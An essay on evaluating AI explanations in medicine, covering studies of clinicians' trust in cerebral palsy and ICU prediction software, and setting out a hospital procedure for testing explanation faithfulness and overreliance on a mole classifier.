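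The software and the clinicians seriously disagreed only about the eighth infant. The software predicted a 76% risk of cerebral palsy, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. Hanne's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did a structured assessment of the infant's movements, and the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to watch the child more closely.

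Clinicians were satisfied with the graph, and it gave them something to examine when they had to defend a decision. It was faithful in a limited sense, because it displayed the software's own output for each stretch. But it did not show what in those five seconds had raised the risk. The clinicians guessed that it was the clenched fist. Sporsem and colleagues warn that such guesses can create an illusion of understanding, in which clinicians assume that the software reasons as they do and give its predictions too much weight.

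This study cannot show whether the clinicians' decisions improved, because it does not report which infants later developed cerebral palsy. It also cannot measure reliance from a single disagreement. Two of the paper's authors had also been informants in the study, and one of them may benefit financially if the software reaches the market. For a hospital, the more useful lesson is that clinicians who cannot describe the explanation they want may recognise it quickly once they use a prototype on real patients.

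### When explanations disagree

Two explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The clinicians saw records of two patients who had deteriorated, as software had predicted. For each patient, two methods each listed the three main factors behind the prediction. In one case, one method ranked the vital sign that had triggered the alarm first, and the other left it out. In the other case, both methods listed the triggering vital sign but ranked it differently.

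The clinicians were not very troubled by this as long as the prediction was accurate. Some said that different pieces of evidence often point to the same decision, and that an alert would make them examine the patient anyway. However, all the predictions they saw were correct, whereas a nurse on a ward does not yet know whether an alert is right and may use the reasons to help her decide. Three participants also said that ambiguous factors could cause confusion.

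Twelve of the 14 said they trusted a system more when it matched their own thinking. One senior doctor preferred a list because it fitted "my ground truth". That match makes the list plausible, but it doesn't show that the list is faithful.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. In the fever example, SHAP gives the fever 17.5 points, while removing the fever lowers the prediction by 30, and both figures are correct. The hospital should worry more if the two explanations would lead a clinician to take different actions, such as checking the patient's breathing or checking for bleeding. It should then test the methods and choose one before use, so that a nurse doesn't have to choose during an emergency. Agreement between methods doesn't prove that their explanations are right, since both may miss the same factor.

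### Reasons that support treatment

In *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) draw on the philosophy of science to propose a stricter standard, epistemic adequacy, which roughly means that an explanation gives someone the right kind of reasons for what she has to do. Their three principles are that explanations should support intervention, that they should suit their audience, and that researchers should test directly whether explanations produce justified trust. They object to evaluations that equate trust with satisfaction or plausibility, since an unfaithful explanation can score well on both.

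Mattioli and Pelillo's first principle is the most demanding. They want explanations of treatment decisions to identify causes that a doctor could act on, because doctors treat patients to change the course of a disease. They criticise heat maps for showing only that a region is correlated with the output. They prefer a system that slightly alters a chest X-ray to show what would have changed its diagnosis of pneumonia.

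Like any counterfactual, though, that picture shows only what would change the software's answer. Removing a shadow from an X-ray might change the answer, but it wouldn't treat the patient's pneumonia. The demand for causes also seems too strong for many diagnostic tools. A dermatologist deciding whether to remove a mole needs signs that distinguish melanoma from harmless moles, and those signs don't have to cause the cancer. The principle applies better to software that recommends a drug or a dose. Mattioli and Pelillo offer a conceptual framework and have not yet systematically tested existing methods against it.

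### A procedure for a hospital

No single test covers all four standards, so a hospital has to combine several. A dermatology clinic that is about to buy the mole classifier could start with these:

1. It writes down what the explanation is for, such as helping doctors decide which flagged moles to remove. Without a stated purpose, any result can look like a success.
2. It asks the manufacturer for faithfulness tests and repeats some of them on local pictures. Staff could photograph 50 harmless moles with and without ink, and check whether the explanation mentions the ink when it changes the result.
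3. To test doctors' understanding, it asks them to predict what the software would advise in a few cases if a named finding were absent.
4. It uses a short questionnaire to find out whether the display is slow, confusing or annoying, and does not treat a high score as evidence of safety.

Next, the clinic needs to check how doctors respond to wrong advice. It can collect past cases in which the software made mistakes, including melanomas it missed, and mix them with a larger number it got right. Doctors record a first judgement, see the advice with or without an explanation, and then decide. The clinic calculates both reliance measures and looks separately at missed cancers and needless removals.

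A single clinic can detect only large effects. Suppose an explanation cut the share of correct judgements that doctors keep against wrong advice from 40% to 15%. By the formula for the larger trial, a clinic would need about 46 judgements in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that fall. Only judgements where the doctor was right at first and the software was wrong would count, and, as in the larger trial, the real number needed would be higher. Several hospitals could pool their results, or a buyer could make such a study a condition of the contract. Finding no difference in a small test would not show that the explanation is safe.

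Once the software is in use, the clinic could have doctors record a first opinion for a random one in five flagged lesions. That would be about 47 of every 1,000 lesions, roughly 38 of them false alarms. Laboratory results show which of the removed lesions were melanomas. For those left in place, the clinic needs follow-up, such as a second photograph after three months, to find melanomas that doctors wrongly dismissed. It also needs to follow up some lesions that the software didn't flag.

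Staff should repeat the faithfulness tests after every software update and whenever the clinic changes its camera or lighting. They should also have doctors occasionally assess cases without the software. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) lists the loss of diagnostic skill among the possible long-term effects of overreliance, and a doctor whose judgement has weakened is less able to catch the software's mistakes.

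The clinic should decide in advance what would make it remove an explanation. Good grounds would include any of these:

- The explanation repeatedly names findings that are not there, or fails to mention something that staff have shown to change the output.
- Doctors abandon correct judgements more often when they see it, and the benefits elsewhere do not clearly outweigh the harm.
- An update changes the explanations, and nobody has tested the new version.
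- It takes up doctors' time without improving their decisions, helping them justify those decisions or exposing faults.

Before switching off an explanation, the clinic should ask the manufacturer whether the product's certified use still covers it without the explanation. If the software performs well on its own, doctors can keep using its advice, along with its tested error rates and the standing information sheet. But if the clinic judged the software safe only because doctors could check its reasons, it should also stop using the advice until it has tested the software without the explanations.
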